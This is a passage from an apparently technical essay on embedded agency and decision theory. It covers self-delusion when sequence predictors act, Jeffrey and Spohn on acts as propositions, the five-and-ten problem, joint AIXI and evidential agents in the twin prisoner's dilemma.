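In a review published with *Selection Theorems*, a sympathetic reader notes that the coherence theorems, which derive a utility function from consistent preferences, assume that the preferences are complete, don't change over time and don't depend on how the agent reached its present situation. Humans don't fit these assumptions, and neither do some financial markets that are hard to exploit. The reviewer also doubts that "agent" is the right category, since a language model trained only to predict text is powerful without fitting the usual picture of an agent. The reviewer recommends studying whatever optimisation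 processes produce, whether or not it looks like an agent.

Another reader remarked a couple of years after the post appeared that little research had followed. The world-model theorems have since improved matters, and Nayebi explicitly presents his as selection theorems in Wentworth's sense. They give numerical bounds and apply to agents that make mistakes, but they mostly concern what information an agent must have. Wentworth also wanted to know what kind of thing a goal is and how an agent relates to the physical system it is made of. The theorems can't answer the first question, because the experimenter supplies the goals. They don't address the second, because they place the agent outside its environment, much as AIXI does.

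## When a predictor is made to act: the prize-or-frog problem

Sequence models illustrate what can happen without Nayebi's assumption that choosing an action amounts to the intervention do(a). A sequence model predicts the next item in a series from the earlier ones, and language models are the best-known kind. To make one act, we can train it on records of an expert at work, let it predict what the expert would do next, and carry out the predicted action. This procedure doesn't compare options or use a utility function, so it seems like an easy way to get an agent without choice.

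*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) uses an example to show what goes wrong when a predictor is made to act. One of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog, and the two arrangements are equally likely. Let θ be the box with the prize and a the box that an expert opens. The expert knows where the prize is, so P(a | θ) is 1 if a = θ and 0 otherwise. The predictor sees which box the expert opens and what is inside, but never sees θ beforehand.

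As a spectator, the model does well. Once the expert opens box 1, Bayes' theorem gives

P(θ = 1 | a = 1) = (1 × ½) / (1 × ½ + 0 × ½) = 1,

so P(prize | a = 1) = 1. The same holds for box 2.

Now the model has to open a box itself. It predicts that the expert would open each box with probability ½, so it picks one at random. Suppose it opens box 1. If it adds this action to its record and goes on predicting as before, then by the formula above it predicts a prize with probability 1. It would have done the same after opening box 2. Ortega and colleagues call this self-delusion, because the model treats its own action as evidence about the world.

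An intervention cuts the link from θ to a, so opening box 1 leaves both arrangements at ½:

P(prize | do(a = 1)) = Σ_θ P(prize | θ, a = 1) · P(θ) = 1 × ½ + 0 × ½ = ½.

This is the right answer for a box opened at random. The model has a ½ chance of picking the prize with or without the delusion, but the delusion would affect other decisions. Suppose the model could pay a small fee to look inside one box before choosing. Looking would raise its chance of getting the prize from ½ to 1, but a model that already predicts a prize from either box would calculate that looking is worth nothing.

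### The same records, a different answer

The second calculation relied on the prize being in place before anyone acted, which the records don't show. Suppose instead that a player points to a box at random, and a hidden assistant slips the prize into it before it opens. The records would look the same. Half the time the prize is in box 1 and the player gets box 1, half the time both are 2, and nobody finds a frog. But the action a now causes the prize's location θ, and an intervention on a doesn't break that link, so P(prize | do(a)) = 1.

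Suppose a player got the prize from box 1. If they had chosen box 2 instead, they would have found a frog in the original game, but the prize in the game with the assistant. The joint distribution of θ, a and the result therefore doesn't determine the output counterfactuals. We also need to know the causal order.

### Learning from results only

The delusion does more damage when the model acts repeatedly. Ortega and colleagues consider a slot machine with five arms. The best arm pays with probability 0.75 and each of the others with probability 0.25. An expert who knows the best arm pulls it 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time.

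Suppose the imitating model pulls arm 3 and wins nothing. A loss is three times as likely on a bad arm, so the odds that arm 3 is the best, against any other arm, should fall to a third of what they were. But an expert is six times as likely to pull arm 3 if it is the best than if another arm is. A model that treats its own pull like an expert's therefore multiplies the odds by 6 × ⅓ = 2, and assigns a higher probability to arm 3 being the best after losing on it.

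Ortega and colleagues show three runs of 20 pulls for each method. In one run, the deluded model pulled a bad arm 19 times, although that arm gave a prize only five times. In another, it also settled on a bad arm. When the model treated its pulls as interventions, it was mostly pulling the best arm by the end of all three runs. Six runs are only an illustration, but they are consistent with the arithmetic.

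Ortega and Braun (2009), in *A Bayesian Rule for Adaptive Control based on Causal Interventions*, had already worked out a general remedy. The designer lists the possible environments and builds a controller for each. The weight of environment m is then

w(m) ∝ P(m) · Πₜ P(oₜ | m, earlier history, aₜ),

where oₜ is what the system observes after its action aₜ. Ordinary Bayesian updating would also multiply by P(aₜ | m, earlier history), the probability that the controller for m would have acted that way. The Bayesian control rule drops these factors. At each step, the system draws an environment at random according to the weights and acts as the controller for that environment would.

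Ortega and Braun compare this with a statistician who simulates data from her own model. She wouldn't update on the simulated data, since it only reflects what she already believes. But if the real source responds to that data, she can learn from the response.

Control engineers rarely run into the problem because they treat actions as inputs to their model, not as random variables within it. This keeps the agent outside the model, as the textbook account does. The delusion appears when we include the agent's actions among the things to predict, as we must to describe an agent as part of the world.

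### Asking for success

A common way to get better-than-average behaviour from a predictor is to condition it on a desired result. For example, a designer can train a model on games labelled with their final scores, then give it a high score and let it predict the moves. Ortega and colleagues object that choosing the goal is itself an action. If we tell the model that it will win the prize, it infers that the prize is in whichever box it opens.

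Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, found a related failure that needs no hidden fact about the world. In their game, a player picks a diamond or a heart three times. Three diamonds always win, any sequence that starts with a heart wins with probability ½, and everything else loses. The model learns from players who pick at random. Of all their games, 1/8 are wins with three diamonds and 1/4 are wins that start with a heart, so

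P(diamond first | win) = (1/8) / (1/8 + 1/4) = 1/3.

The model therefore starts with a heart two times out of three, even though starting with a diamond would guarantee a win. This is guaranteed because the model would follow a first diamond with two more. Its overall chance of winning is 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3.

Intervening on the first card doesn't help. P(win | do(diamond)) is only ¼, because the random players still supply the other two cards. The model needs to predict how it will play those cards itself. Some agents are designed to do this, but this model's records are of other players. Retraining the model on its own winning games does help, since each round doubles the odds of a diamond to a heart, from 1:2 to 1:1 to 2:1 and so on. Douglas and colleagues prove that repeating this process leads to an optimal policy in any finite game of this kind, provided the original players sometimes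 tried every action.

### Whether the intervention is a free choice

Gary Drescher, who writes about choice in deterministic worlds, remarked that Pearl's formalism "models free will rather than mechanical choice". This is a serious objection to using do(a) in an account that is supposed to leave choice out. The operator separates an action from all its causes, but the model's output is caused by its parameters, its input and a random number generator.

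Pearl introduced the do(x) operator because ordinary conditional probabilities can be a bad guide to action. As he points out in a *Causal, Casual and Curious* column, people who based their actions on them would avoid the doctor to make serious illness less likely. He describes do(x) as "mini-surgery" on a causal model. This specifies how to change the diagram, but it doesn't explain why the changed diagram describes a machine whose wiring is intact.

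In Drescher's own account, choice is a kind of computation. In *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation* (2009), he imagines a deterministic virtual world in which an agent has fruit on one side and a cliff on the other. The agent works out what would be the case if it moved each way, and moves towards the fruit. Drescher doubts that Pearl's counterfactuals are necessarily the right ones for this computation. In a deterministic universe, the state of the world a billion years ago either leads to Drescher's hand going up now or doesn't. If he wants it to have been a state that does, he need only raise his hand, although doing so causes nothing in the past. Pearl's counterfactuals would treat raising the hand as an intervention, which cuts this connection between the action and the past state.

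### Recording who acted

In the box example, we can get the right answer without cutting anything. Add a variable s for who opened the box, and assume that this doesn't depend on where the prize is. The expert follows the prize as before. The model doesn't know where the prize is, so P(a | θ, s = model) is ½ for either box and either arrangement. Ordinary conditioning now gives

P(θ = 1 | a = 1, s = model) = (½ × ½) / (½ × ½ + ½ × ½) = ½,

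and so P(prize | a = 1, s = model) = ½, the same as with the intervention. The deluded model had left out a relevant fact, which is that an uninformed system opened the box.

If the records don't show whether the expert or the model made each opening, they give the wrong probability of a prize for both. When the model made a fraction q of the openings, P(prize | a) = 1 − q/2. With q = ½ this is 0.75, which is too low for the expert and too high for the model.

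In *Intervening is Conditioning*, Huber argues for a general version of this reply. Someone who learns only that X = x should condition on that, but someone who learns that X = x "has been made true" has stronger evidence, and conditioning on all of it gives the post-intervention probability. But Huber's formula holds the probabilities of the background conditions fixed, so it assumes the independence that we got in the box example from knowing how the model picks.

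So the predictor has to learn what its own actions depend on. It can't learn this from the expert's records, because they contain no cases with s = model, which makes P(prize | a, s = model) zero divided by zero. Ortega and colleagues solve this by letting the model act during training. After each action, the expert reveals what it would have done, and the model learns to predict that, but the history continues from the model's action. They prove that ordinary prediction then gives the same probabilities as intervening on past actions. The model doesn't need an explicit do-operator, because the past actions in its training histories are its own.

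They also recommend treating x and do(x) as different symbols, which in effect attaches the source label to every item. Three binary items then have 64 possible histories instead of 8.

Without an expert available, the method fails. If the expert opened box 1 in some record and the model opens box 2, the record doesn't show what happens next. We can't use the ending from a record that starts with box 2, because the prize was in a different place in that record. Collecting more records doesn't help. Researchers still treat this missing information as a central difficulty for imitation, for instance in *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026).

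A model can instead learn from the results of its own attempts. Douglas and colleagues trained a small model on experts opening a padlock with 15 switches. Ten switches had the same correct setting every time. The correct settings of the other five varied, and only the experts knew them. After this training, the model predicted that its own attempts would work, as the experts' always had. Further training on its own attempts, with the failures labelled, cut the gap between its predictions and the truth from 1.39 to 0.18 nats. Its success rate barely changed, rising from 16.3% to 17.1%. This is expected, because the training made the model's predictions reflect that it was guessing but gave it no way to find the code.

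### When the source is not enough

The reply gives the same answer as the intervention only if the model's action is independent of where the prize is. Suppose whoever fills the boxes first runs an exact copy of the model, random numbers included, and puts the prize in the box that the copy opens. Then P(prize | a, s = model) = 1, but P(prize | do(a)) is still ½, because the prize is in place before the model acts. A model that used ½ would assign even odds to a frog, although the box it opens would always contain the prize. The correct probability would be ½ if a technician forced the model to open a randomly selected box.

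This is the old dispute between evidential and causal decision theory, as in the twin prisoner's dilemma. Meek and Glymour (1994) argue in *Conditioning and Intervening* that much of it comes from confusing an event with an action to bring that event about. Stern (2019) explains in *Decision and Intervention* that, on their view, an agent can use the same conditional formula whether or not she represents herself as intervening. The result agrees with causal decision theory if she does and with evidential decision theory if she doesn't.

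Schwarz replies in *Interventionist decision theory without interventions* that there may be no intervention to condition on. If an agent's disposition fully determines what she does, no separate event sets her action independently of its causes, yet she still faces a decision. Random electrical activity in her muscles could be such an event, but the resulting movement would hardly count as something she did. In the box example, s = model therefore has to stand for the model's normal way of producing an action, whatever that depends on, and not for an interruption of that process.

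Schwarz also shows that uncertainty about the causal model can bring back a spurious correlation. Suppose there are two equally likely kinds of game. In one, the prize is in box 1 with probability 0.9, and the model opens box 1 with probability 0.9, independently of where the prize is. In the other, both probabilities are 0.1. Before acting, the model gives a probability of 0.5 to the prize being in box 1. If it opens box 1, it becomes 90% sure that it is in the first kind of game, and the probability that the prize is in box 1 rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. This prediction is correct, but it is not a reason to open box 1, because opening the box doesn't affect where the prize is in either kind of game. Schwarz adopts Stern's remedy, which is to evaluate the action separately in each kind of game and then average the results using the original weights. This gives 0.5 again.

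Stern points out in *The Chances of Choices* that evidence about later events also causes a problem. An agent who already has evidence about an effect of her action need not treat the action as independent of things it doesn't affect. The same problem arises when we condition on a goal. If we tell the model that it will win, then P(θ = 1 | a = 1, s = model, prize) = 1, even though the label is correct and the model picked at random.

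### Do trained models still make this mistake?

Several recent experiments found behaviour that looks like self-delusion, although most allow other explanations. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025), language models tended to repeat the most frequent action in their history, even when the history showed that another action earned higher rewards. Reinforcement learning reduced this tendency but did not remove it. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), agents had 50 rounds to find out which of two partners was better at a task. In many of the 30 runs, they settled on one partner, sometimes the worse one, within a few rounds and stayed with it. The deluded slot-machine player behaves like this, but so would a system that copies recent text or explores too little.

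*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) comes closer to isolating the error. Models were less willing to change an answer when they could see it than when the experimenters hid it. They could have worked the answer out again, so seeing it gave them no new information about the question. Their extra confidence therefore seems to come from counting their own output as evidence. Further tests gave evidence against simple copying, since models readily abandoned wrong answers that the experimenters had substituted for their own.

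In another experiment, the experimenters added a sentence to a model's reasoning as it worked through a grid task. According to the sentence, the model had looked at the grid again and found that its second-favourite move was correct, although no second look had taken place. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports that the model switched to that move every time when its confidence in its first choice was below 0.7, and 62.5% of the time when its confidence was at least 0.95. The model apparently treated a sentence in its own reasoning as a report of an observation, but this isn't quite a case of a model misled by its own action, because the experimenters wrote the sentence.

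The most detailed evidence comes from Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave models a list of words with numbers attached and asked them to keep a running total as new words arrived. They then edited the models' earlier answers to include more or fewer mistakes. Models that had more mistakes in their history were less accurate at turn 100, even though an answer counted as correct if it added properly to the previous total, whether or not that total was right. Models with over 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect after an error-free history, but they also got worse when the history contained errors. The hidden variable may be the kind of author. In human writing, someone who has made many mistakes will probably make more, so a good predictor continues the text with more mistakes.

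Qwen3 models that reason before answering did not have this problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. The first is that reinforcement learning may have trained the models to give the right answer instead of a likely continuation. That would fit the source calculation, because this training uses the model's own outputs, which supply the cases that an expert's records lack. The second is that the models may not consult their earlier answers, and their written reasoning never referred back to them. Deleting the history also helped the models that don't reason first, which supports the second explanation. A model that avoids the error only by ignoring its past actions would still be at risk in a task like the slot machine, where it has to remember which arm it pulled to learn from the result.

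## An agent that already knows what it will do

A predictor can mislead itself by treating its past actions as evidence about the world. An agent can run into similar trouble with an action it has not yet taken if it has read its own source code or knows its habits well enough to be sure what it will do. Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, from *The Logic of Decision* (1965), seems to suit such an agent because it treats acts as propositions, so "I will take the bus" has a probability, just as "it will rain" does.

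### Acts as propositions

Leonard Savage's earlier theory kept acts separate from everything else. States of the world had probabilities, consequences had utilities, and an act was a function that assigned a consequence to every state. Jeffrey put all of these into one collection of propositions, with probabilities and utilities for acts and events alike. Spohn (1977), in *Where Luce and Krantz Do Really Generalize Savage's Decision Model*, gives the condition that connects the two numbers. If a proposition A divides into mutually exclusive cases A₁, A₂ and so on, and P(A) is not zero, then

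U(A) = Σᵢ U(Aᵢ) · P(Aᵢ | A).

The utility of an act is therefore an average over the ways it might turn out. Take the woman who is deciding whether to walk to campus or catch the bus, and suppose she gives herself a probability of 0.1 of walking. The chance of rain is 0.8, so she walks in the rain with probability 0.08 and in the dry with probability 0.02. These are worth −5 and +5, which gives

U(walk) = (0.08 × (−5) + 0.02 × 5) / 0.1 = −3.

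If she thought she had only one chance in a thousand of walking, the top and bottom of the fraction would both be a hundred times smaller and the answer would still be −3. But if she is certain she will take the bus, the fraction is zero divided by zero. The utility of walking is then undefined in Jeffrey's theory, so she can't use the theory to conclude that the bus is better.

### Whether deliberation excludes prediction

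Spohn thinks it is a mistake for a model of a decision to include probabilities for the acts under consideration, because those probabilities play no part in the decision. The woman needs to know how likely she is to get wet if she walks and how much she would mind, but not how likely she is to walk. The calculation above supports him, since the probability of walking cancelled out.

The principle also rules out unconditional probabilities for anything that depends on what the agent does. Suppose her chance of getting wet is 0.8 if she walks and 0 if she takes the bus. If her overall probability of getting wet is 0.08, her probability of walking must be 0.1, but under the principle she can't give walking any probability.

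Spohn also has an argument about betting. Suppose someone offers the agent a bet on her own walking, with a gain of g if she walks and a loss of s if she doesn't. Accepting and walking is worth g − 3, accepting and taking the bus is worth −s, and refusing and taking the bus is worth 0. She should accept whenever g is more than 3, however large s is. Normally the odds people accept indicate how likely they think an event is, but whether she should accept this bet doesn't depend on the odds.

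People seem to predict their own acts. Spohn, for example, remarks that he is very unlikely to wear shorts outdoors next winter. He takes this to mean that he is unlikely to face a situation in which shorts would be best, such as a heatwave or an offer of 1,000 marks for wearing them. Predictions of future decisions therefore don't conflict with the principle, which covers only the decision at hand.

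Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, argues that the betting argument threatens the theory of rational choice. Suppose an agent prefers a to b, and someone offers her a ticket that pays S if she does a. She should be willing to pay any price up to S, because she can make sure she wins. If her betting rate measures her belief, she must be certain that she will do a. Then b is no longer a serious possibility for her, so a is her only option and there are no others for principles of rational choice to rule out. Levi concludes that probabilities for one's own options can't be the ones that determine expected values, and that without this role they are a "useless epiphenomenon". He doesn't claim that such probabilities are incoherent.

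Rabinowicz (2002), in *Does practical deliberation crowd out self-prediction?*, criticises both the betting argument and the argument from uselessness. By Levi's account, Rabinowicz objects that someone may be willing to buy the ticket and do *a* as a package without being willing to buy the ticket alone. If she has any doubt about whether she will do *a*, she should hesitate to pay *S* for a ticket that can return at most *S*. In reply, Levi rules out such doubt by defining an option as something she will carry out if she chooses it. This definition is reasonable, but it assumes full control, which an agent made of ordinary physical parts may not have.

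The philosopher James Joyce agrees that beliefs about one's own acts don't help to justify those acts, but he thinks no plausible account of agency can do without them. Hájek, in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016), rejects the main arguments for the ban on such beliefs and points out that, under the ban, the usual definition of conditional probability, P(o | a) = P(o and a)/P(a), would fail for every option whenever anyone deliberated.

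Spohn can avoid this problem by not using the definition. He prefers a model by Peter Fishburn in which each act comes with its own probability distribution over consequences. Walking then has a distribution even for someone who is certain not to walk, so there is no division by zero. But the distributions are inputs to the theory. They are output counterfactuals, one for each act, and the agent's beliefs about what will actually happen don't determine them.

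Liu and Price (2018), in *Deliberation and Prediction*, argue that the disagreement is largely a matter of terms or of which model one chooses. Spohn's later work fits this view. In *Foundations of Decision Theory and Free Will*, he writes that acts have causes in an observer's model but none in the agent's own decision model, which is the observer's model with the arrows into the act deleted. Spohn denies that either model is primary, because he thinks a complete psychology also needs the agent's normative point of view.

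Spohn's theory therefore openly treats choice as a primitive. The agent's model contains a variable for the act but deliberately leaves out what determines its value. A person can use such a model because she rarely knows for certain what she is about to do. It is less clear what a program should do if it can derive its own output from its code, because using the model would require it to leave out something it can prove.

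### Proving that ten dollars are worth nothing

The five-and-ten problem shows what can happen when a program reasons about its own code. An agent can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, and it cares only about money. In the version in *Embedded Agency*, the agent knows its own code and the code of the world, which pays out the value of whichever bill the agent takes. The agent searches for a proof of a sentence of the form "if I take the five I get x, and if I take the ten I get y", with x greater than y. If it finds one, it takes the five. Otherwise it takes the ten.

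This seems safe, since the ten pays more. But let S be the sentence "if the agent takes the five, it gets 5, and if it takes the ten, it gets 0".

1. Suppose that S has a proof and that the search is long enough to reach it.
2. The agent then finds a proof that favours the five, so it takes the five.
3. The world pays 5, which makes the first half of S true.
4. The agent doesn't take the ten. In logic, "if p then q" is true whenever p is false, so the second half of S is true as well.
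5. Therefore, if S is provable, S is true. The agent can work through steps 1 to 4 itself, so it can prove this conditional.
6. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" can also prove S.
7. S is therefore provable, and given enough time the agent finds the proof and takes the five.

The agent has proved a true statement, "if the agent takes the ten, it gets nothing," but the statement is true only because the agent doesn't take the ten. "If the agent takes the ten, it gets a million" would be true for the same reason. Demski and Garrabrant call the agent's proof spurious. More thinking doesn't correct the error, because the agent's own action keeps the statement true.

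The agent might instead search for any proofs about payoffs, starting with the shortest, and take the bill with the higher proven payoff. In this simple world it would take the ten, because the correct payoffs have very short proofs. But if we replace the world with a provably equivalent but much more complicated program, a proof of the correct payoffs has to work through the complications, while a spurious proof can avoid them and may be shorter.

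People don't seem to have this problem. Someone who knows she will take the ten may have odd ideas about taking the five, such as that she would have to be blind to do it. These ideas do no harm because they concern the worse option, whereas the program's absurd belief concerns the better one.

### Making room for the other act

A natural response is that no real agent can be certain of its own behaviour, since its hardware might fail. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015) build this uncertainty into their definitions in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*. Their agent has a deterministic policy, but its model of the world must give every action a positive probability, because otherwise the agent couldn't condition on the action. They accept that the model therefore doesn't match reality.

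Even when an action has positive probability, so that the fraction in Jeffrey's formula is well defined, the answer may still not be sensible. Suppose a robot always goes left at a fork unless a cosmic ray damages its circuits. The left road is worth 5. The right road is worth 10 to a working robot and −100 to a damaged one. The robot goes right only when it is damaged, so the expected utility of going right is −100, and it keeps going left. Demski and Garrabrant use a case like this to show that an agent considering an alternative action should not imagine a hardware failure.

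One possible solution is epsilon-exploration, in which the agent takes each action some small fraction of the time. If it takes the ten in one round out of a hundred, it will learn that the ten is worth 10 and can switch to it. This assumes that the agent plays many similar games and can't tell when it is about to explore. If it could tell, it could treat exploration as a special case and learn nothing about its normal behaviour. One way to keep exploration unpredictable to the agent is to have it take a different action whenever it is too sure of what it will do.

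Exploration also relies on an action having the same results whether the agent takes it at random or as a regular policy. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an applicant for a job as a security guard whose interviewer can read her source code. A single random theft might be profitable, because the interviewer couldn't foresee it or might forgive it as an anomaly, but she would lose the job if she stole habitually. She would learn from exploration that stealing is profitable, which is true of rare random thefts but not of the policy she is considering.

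A proof-based agent can use a similar rule, known as playing chicken. Before it compares payoffs, it looks for a proof that it won't take the ten, and if it finds one, it takes the ten. According to S, taking the ten pays 0, but the agent can easily prove that it pays 10. A proof of S would therefore lead to a proof that the agent won't take the ten. The rule would then make the agent take the ten, so the proof system would have proved something false. So the agent can't find a proof of S, as long as the proof system is sound and the agent searches long enough when it applies the rule.

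The rule works by making the agent unpredictable to itself. It also limits what others can tell the agent, because nobody can give a contrarian a correct prediction of what she will do before she does it. Demski and Garrabrant point out that a predictor can control an agent that goes along with predictions. When several predictions would each come true if announced, the predictor can pick which one to announce.

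### Two ways to avoid an impossible world

The question underlying these repairs is what it means for a program to return something it doesn't return. In *Two alternatives to logical counterfactuals*, the AI researcher Jessica Taylor notes that a world in which the same code on the same input gives a different output is logically incoherent, so anyone who reasons about it for long enough will reach a contradiction. She offers two ways to do without such worlds.

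The first, counterfactual nonrealism, gives up the idea that there is a fact about what would have happened. The agent uses only ordinary conditionals, which it can do because it is still uncertain about its own action. Taylor illustrates the difference with the Kennedy assassination. Almost everyone accepts the conditional "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, then someone else did", but most people doubt the counterfactual "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, then someone else would have". An agent choosing between the two bills needs only the conditional "if I take the ten, I get 10", and after it has acted, there is no further question about what it would have got by taking the other bill.

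This assumes that the agent stays uncertain until it acts, and Taylor thinks the approach probably needs the chicken rule to guarantee it. She also mentions a problem for that rule, called troll bridge. A troll blows up a bridge if the agent crosses it only because of the rule. If the agent could prove that crossing leads to an explosion, it would cross only if the rule forced it to, and then the troll would blow up the bridge. So if "crossing leads to an explosion" is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem, it is therefore provable. The agent doesn't cross, although it could have crossed safely for ordinary reasons.

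Taylor's other proposal, policy-dependent source code, changes the program along with the action. To consider taking the ten, the agent imagines that its code is different, for instance that it is a copy of its actual code modified to return "ten" in this one situation. The world program then returns 10, and no contradiction arises.

This method assumes we know what else changes when the code changes. If a second copy of the program is running elsewhere, someone has to decide whether the imagined change applies to that copy too. The method also resembles the way an outsider looks at a decision problem. Demski and Garrabrant observe that anyone who can consider putting different agents into a problem has already divided the world into an agent and "the rest of the universe with a hole for the agent". They regard making this division as most of the work.

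### Joint AIXI and its own actions

An agent that learns may have no proof of what it will do, but it can become very good at predicting its own actions. Wyeth and Hutter study a variant of AIXI called joint AIXI, in which each hypothesis is a program that generates the whole sequence of actions and percepts.

In ordinary AIXI, a hypothesis gains or loses weight only through its predictions of percepts. In joint AIXI, it also gains weight by predicting the agent's actions. If h is the history so far and a is the next action, the weight of hypothesis ν becomes

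w(ν | h, a) ∝ w(ν) · ν(h, a),

where ν(h, a) is the probability that ν gives to the history and the action together. Considering an action therefore changes what the agent believes about the world, much as it does in Jeffrey's theory.

In an environment that returns each digit the agent outputs, ordinary AIXI's distribution learns the pattern whatever the agent does. Joint AIXI's distribution can fail to learn it, but only on action sequences that no computer program could generate. When it fails, the probability it gives to the correct digit does not converge to 1, and the probability it gives to the whole sequence of correct percepts tends to zero.

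The failure is only that joint AIXI can keep assigning non-negligible probability to the sequence ending. A program can stop producing output, so joint AIXI's probabilities for the next digit may add up to less than 1. Suppose it gives 0.6 to the correct digit and 0.0001 to the wrong one, with the rest on the sequence ending. Normalisation divides both by their sum, which raises the correct digit's probability to 0.9998. Since the normalised predictions converge in deterministic environments, the wrong digit's probability must become negligible relative to the correct digit's, even on the worst sequences.

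Wyeth and Hutter doubt that the repair extends to random environments, but this is an open problem. In their proof, an adversary chooses the actions, and it is not known whether joint AIXI would ever choose them itself, because little is known about its behaviour. Computing joint AIXI's actions is harder than running any program among its hypotheses, so none of those programs describes the agent correctly and the standard convergence theorems don't apply.

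An earlier variant, reflective AIXI, avoids this mismatch. It gives the hypotheses access to an oracle that answers questions about programs that use the same oracle, so the agent's own behaviour can be one of the hypotheses. Wyeth and Hutter think this resolves the problems they found, although the agent still needs unlimited computing power.

### Playing against a copy

Self-prediction matters most when other agents resemble the predictor, as in the twin prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and if only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0.

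Let p be the probability that the other player does the same as the agent, whichever act the agent chooses. Conditioning on each act gives

U(cooperate) = 3p + 0 × (1 − p) = 3p,

U(defect) = 1 × p + 5 × (1 − p) = 5 − 4p.

Cooperating is better when 3p is greater than 5 − 4p, which means when p is above 5/7, or about 0.71.

| Chance of matching | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.50 | 3.00 |
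| 5/7 | 2.14 | 2.14 |
| 0.90 | 2.70 | 1.40 |
| 1.00 | 3.00 | 1.00 |

Causal decision theory replaces p with c, the probability that the other player cooperates, and the agent's act does not change c. Cooperating is then worth 3c and defecting 1 + 4c, so defecting is always better by 1 + c.

Treating one's own act as evidence looks much worse in the toxoplasmosis problem, which Everitt and colleagues also discuss. A parasite makes people fond of cats and also makes them unwell, and the agent has to decide whether to pet a kitten. Suppose 10% of people have the parasite, and 80% of infected people pet kittens but only 40% of the others do. The probability of having the parasite is then about 0.18 for someone who pets the kitten and 0.04 for someone who doesn't. If petting is worth 1 and having the parasite is worth −10, evidential decision theory gives about −0.82 for petting and −0.36 for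 not petting. The agent therefore leaves the kitten alone, although petting can't infect anyone. Causal decision theory keeps the chance of infection at 10% for both acts, which gives 0 for petting and −1 for not petting, so the agent pets the kitten.

Meulemans and colleagues nevertheless build their embedded Bayesian agents on the evidential rule. They argue that it makes cooperation possible and suits current AI models, which estimate conditional probabilities and don't easily support interventions. Their agents hold beliefs about "universes", each of which gives probabilities for the agent's actions as well as its observations, so an action can count as evidence about the other players.

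In one example, two identical agents play repeated rounds and care only about the current one. The payoffs are 3, 2, 1 and 0 instead of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Neither agent knows that the other is a copy, but each starts with a probability α that it is. Otherwise, each assumes that the other's policy is an independent draw from the same pool. Let mₖ be the probability that a policy from the pool defects in the first k rounds when its opponent does too. Both agents defect until

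α > mₖ / (1 + mₖ),

and cooperate from then on. If α is 0.1 and mₖ halves with each of the first few rounds, the right-hand side is 0.111 after three rounds and 0.059 after four. The agents therefore defect four times and cooperate from the fifth round.

They learn to cooperate by defecting together, because every matching move is evidence that they are copies. If α is too small, this evidence never becomes strong enough and they defect forever. Meulemans and colleagues argue for a large α because a universe with two identical agents has a shorter description than one with two different agents. This is a reason to expect similar agents before seeing any evidence. It doesn't settle whether an agent should treat its own act as evidence, which causal decision theorists deny.

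### Where the best response enters

The agent's distribution over universes, ρ, has two parts. The self-model ρ(a | h) predicts the agent's next action a after history h, and the environment model ρ(e | h, a) predicts the next observation e. So far the agent only predicts, and its description includes no notion of choice.

To get an agent that acts, Meulemans and colleagues remove the self-model and put an arbitrary policy π in its place. They call the result ρ^π and define the embedded best response as

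π* ∈ arg max over π of V(ρ^π),

where V is the expected discounted reward. The maximum is over all possible policies, so every action is an option again, including those the agent is almost sure it won't take. The self-model plays no part in this comparison. Meulemans and colleagues say so themselves, and add that the self-model will still converge to the agent's real policy if the agent's beliefs give some weight to the true universe.

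This partly agrees with Spohn, because the agent's overall probability for its own act cancels out of the comparison. But the act's probability within each universe does matter. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, cooperating raises the weight of universes in which agents like this one cooperate, and without that effect the agent would defect.

Another version of the agent relies more on its self-model. It still maximises by comparing options, but only for its next action, and it uses the self-model to predict everything it will do afterwards. As the self-model learns to predict these one-step improvements, the agent in effect plans further ahead, and under additional assumptions it eventually behaves like a full planner.

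Meulemans and colleagues also describe the process without separating the agent from its environment. If every possible universe is deterministic, conditioning on an action excludes the universes in which the agent does something else. The agent takes the action that leaves the most weight on universes with high rewards, as though it were deciding which universe it lives in. Only one of these universes is real, and it already contains the agent's action, so this "deciding" is a calculation over the agent's beliefs. The calculation defines choice without treating it as primitive, provided that the conditional probabilities exist.

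Probabilities conditional on each action are defined only if every action has a positive probability after every history, a condition called a grain of uncertainty. This condition is easy to meet at the start, for instance by including one universe in which everything happens at random. But an agent with a deterministic policy becomes ever more certain of what it will do, and in the limit the other actions have probability zero, so Jeffrey's fraction is again undefined for them.

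Meulemans and colleagues define the missing conditional probabilities with a conditional completion. They take a sequence of distributions that give every action a positive probability and approach the agent's actual beliefs, then use the limit of the conditional probabilities. In their example, both players cooperate with probability 1 − ε and both defect with probability ε. However small ε is, the other player is certain to defect if the agent does. With the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, defecting is therefore worth 1 and cooperating is worth 3.

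We could just as well give the probability ε to the case in which only the agent defects. As ε shrinks, this series also approaches certainty that both players will cooperate. But now the other player cooperates even if the agent defects, so defecting is worth 5. The agent's best action therefore depends on which series we use, even though both approach the same belief.

Something other than the agent's predictions has to determine the choice between them. To define an equilibrium that doesn't depend on each agent's private beliefs, Meulemans and colleagues add a distribution over possible universes. This distribution reflects relations between agents, which may arise naturally, as with genetic kinship, or be imposed by a designer who makes an agent play against itself.

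Learning doesn't remove the need for this extra information. The convergence theorems guarantee accurate predictions along the path the agent actually follows. An agent that must also learn its rewards could believe that any departure from its usual policy would be a disaster, and if it never departs from that policy, it never sees evidence against this belief. Its predictions are then perfect, but it may still be passing up a much better action, like the program that takes the five dollars. Random exploration could expose the mistake, but the agent would sometimes take actions that really are disastrous. Infra-Bayesian physicalism instead leaves the agent's uncertainty about its own behaviour imprecise.

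## Infra-Bayesian physicalism: computations in place of actions

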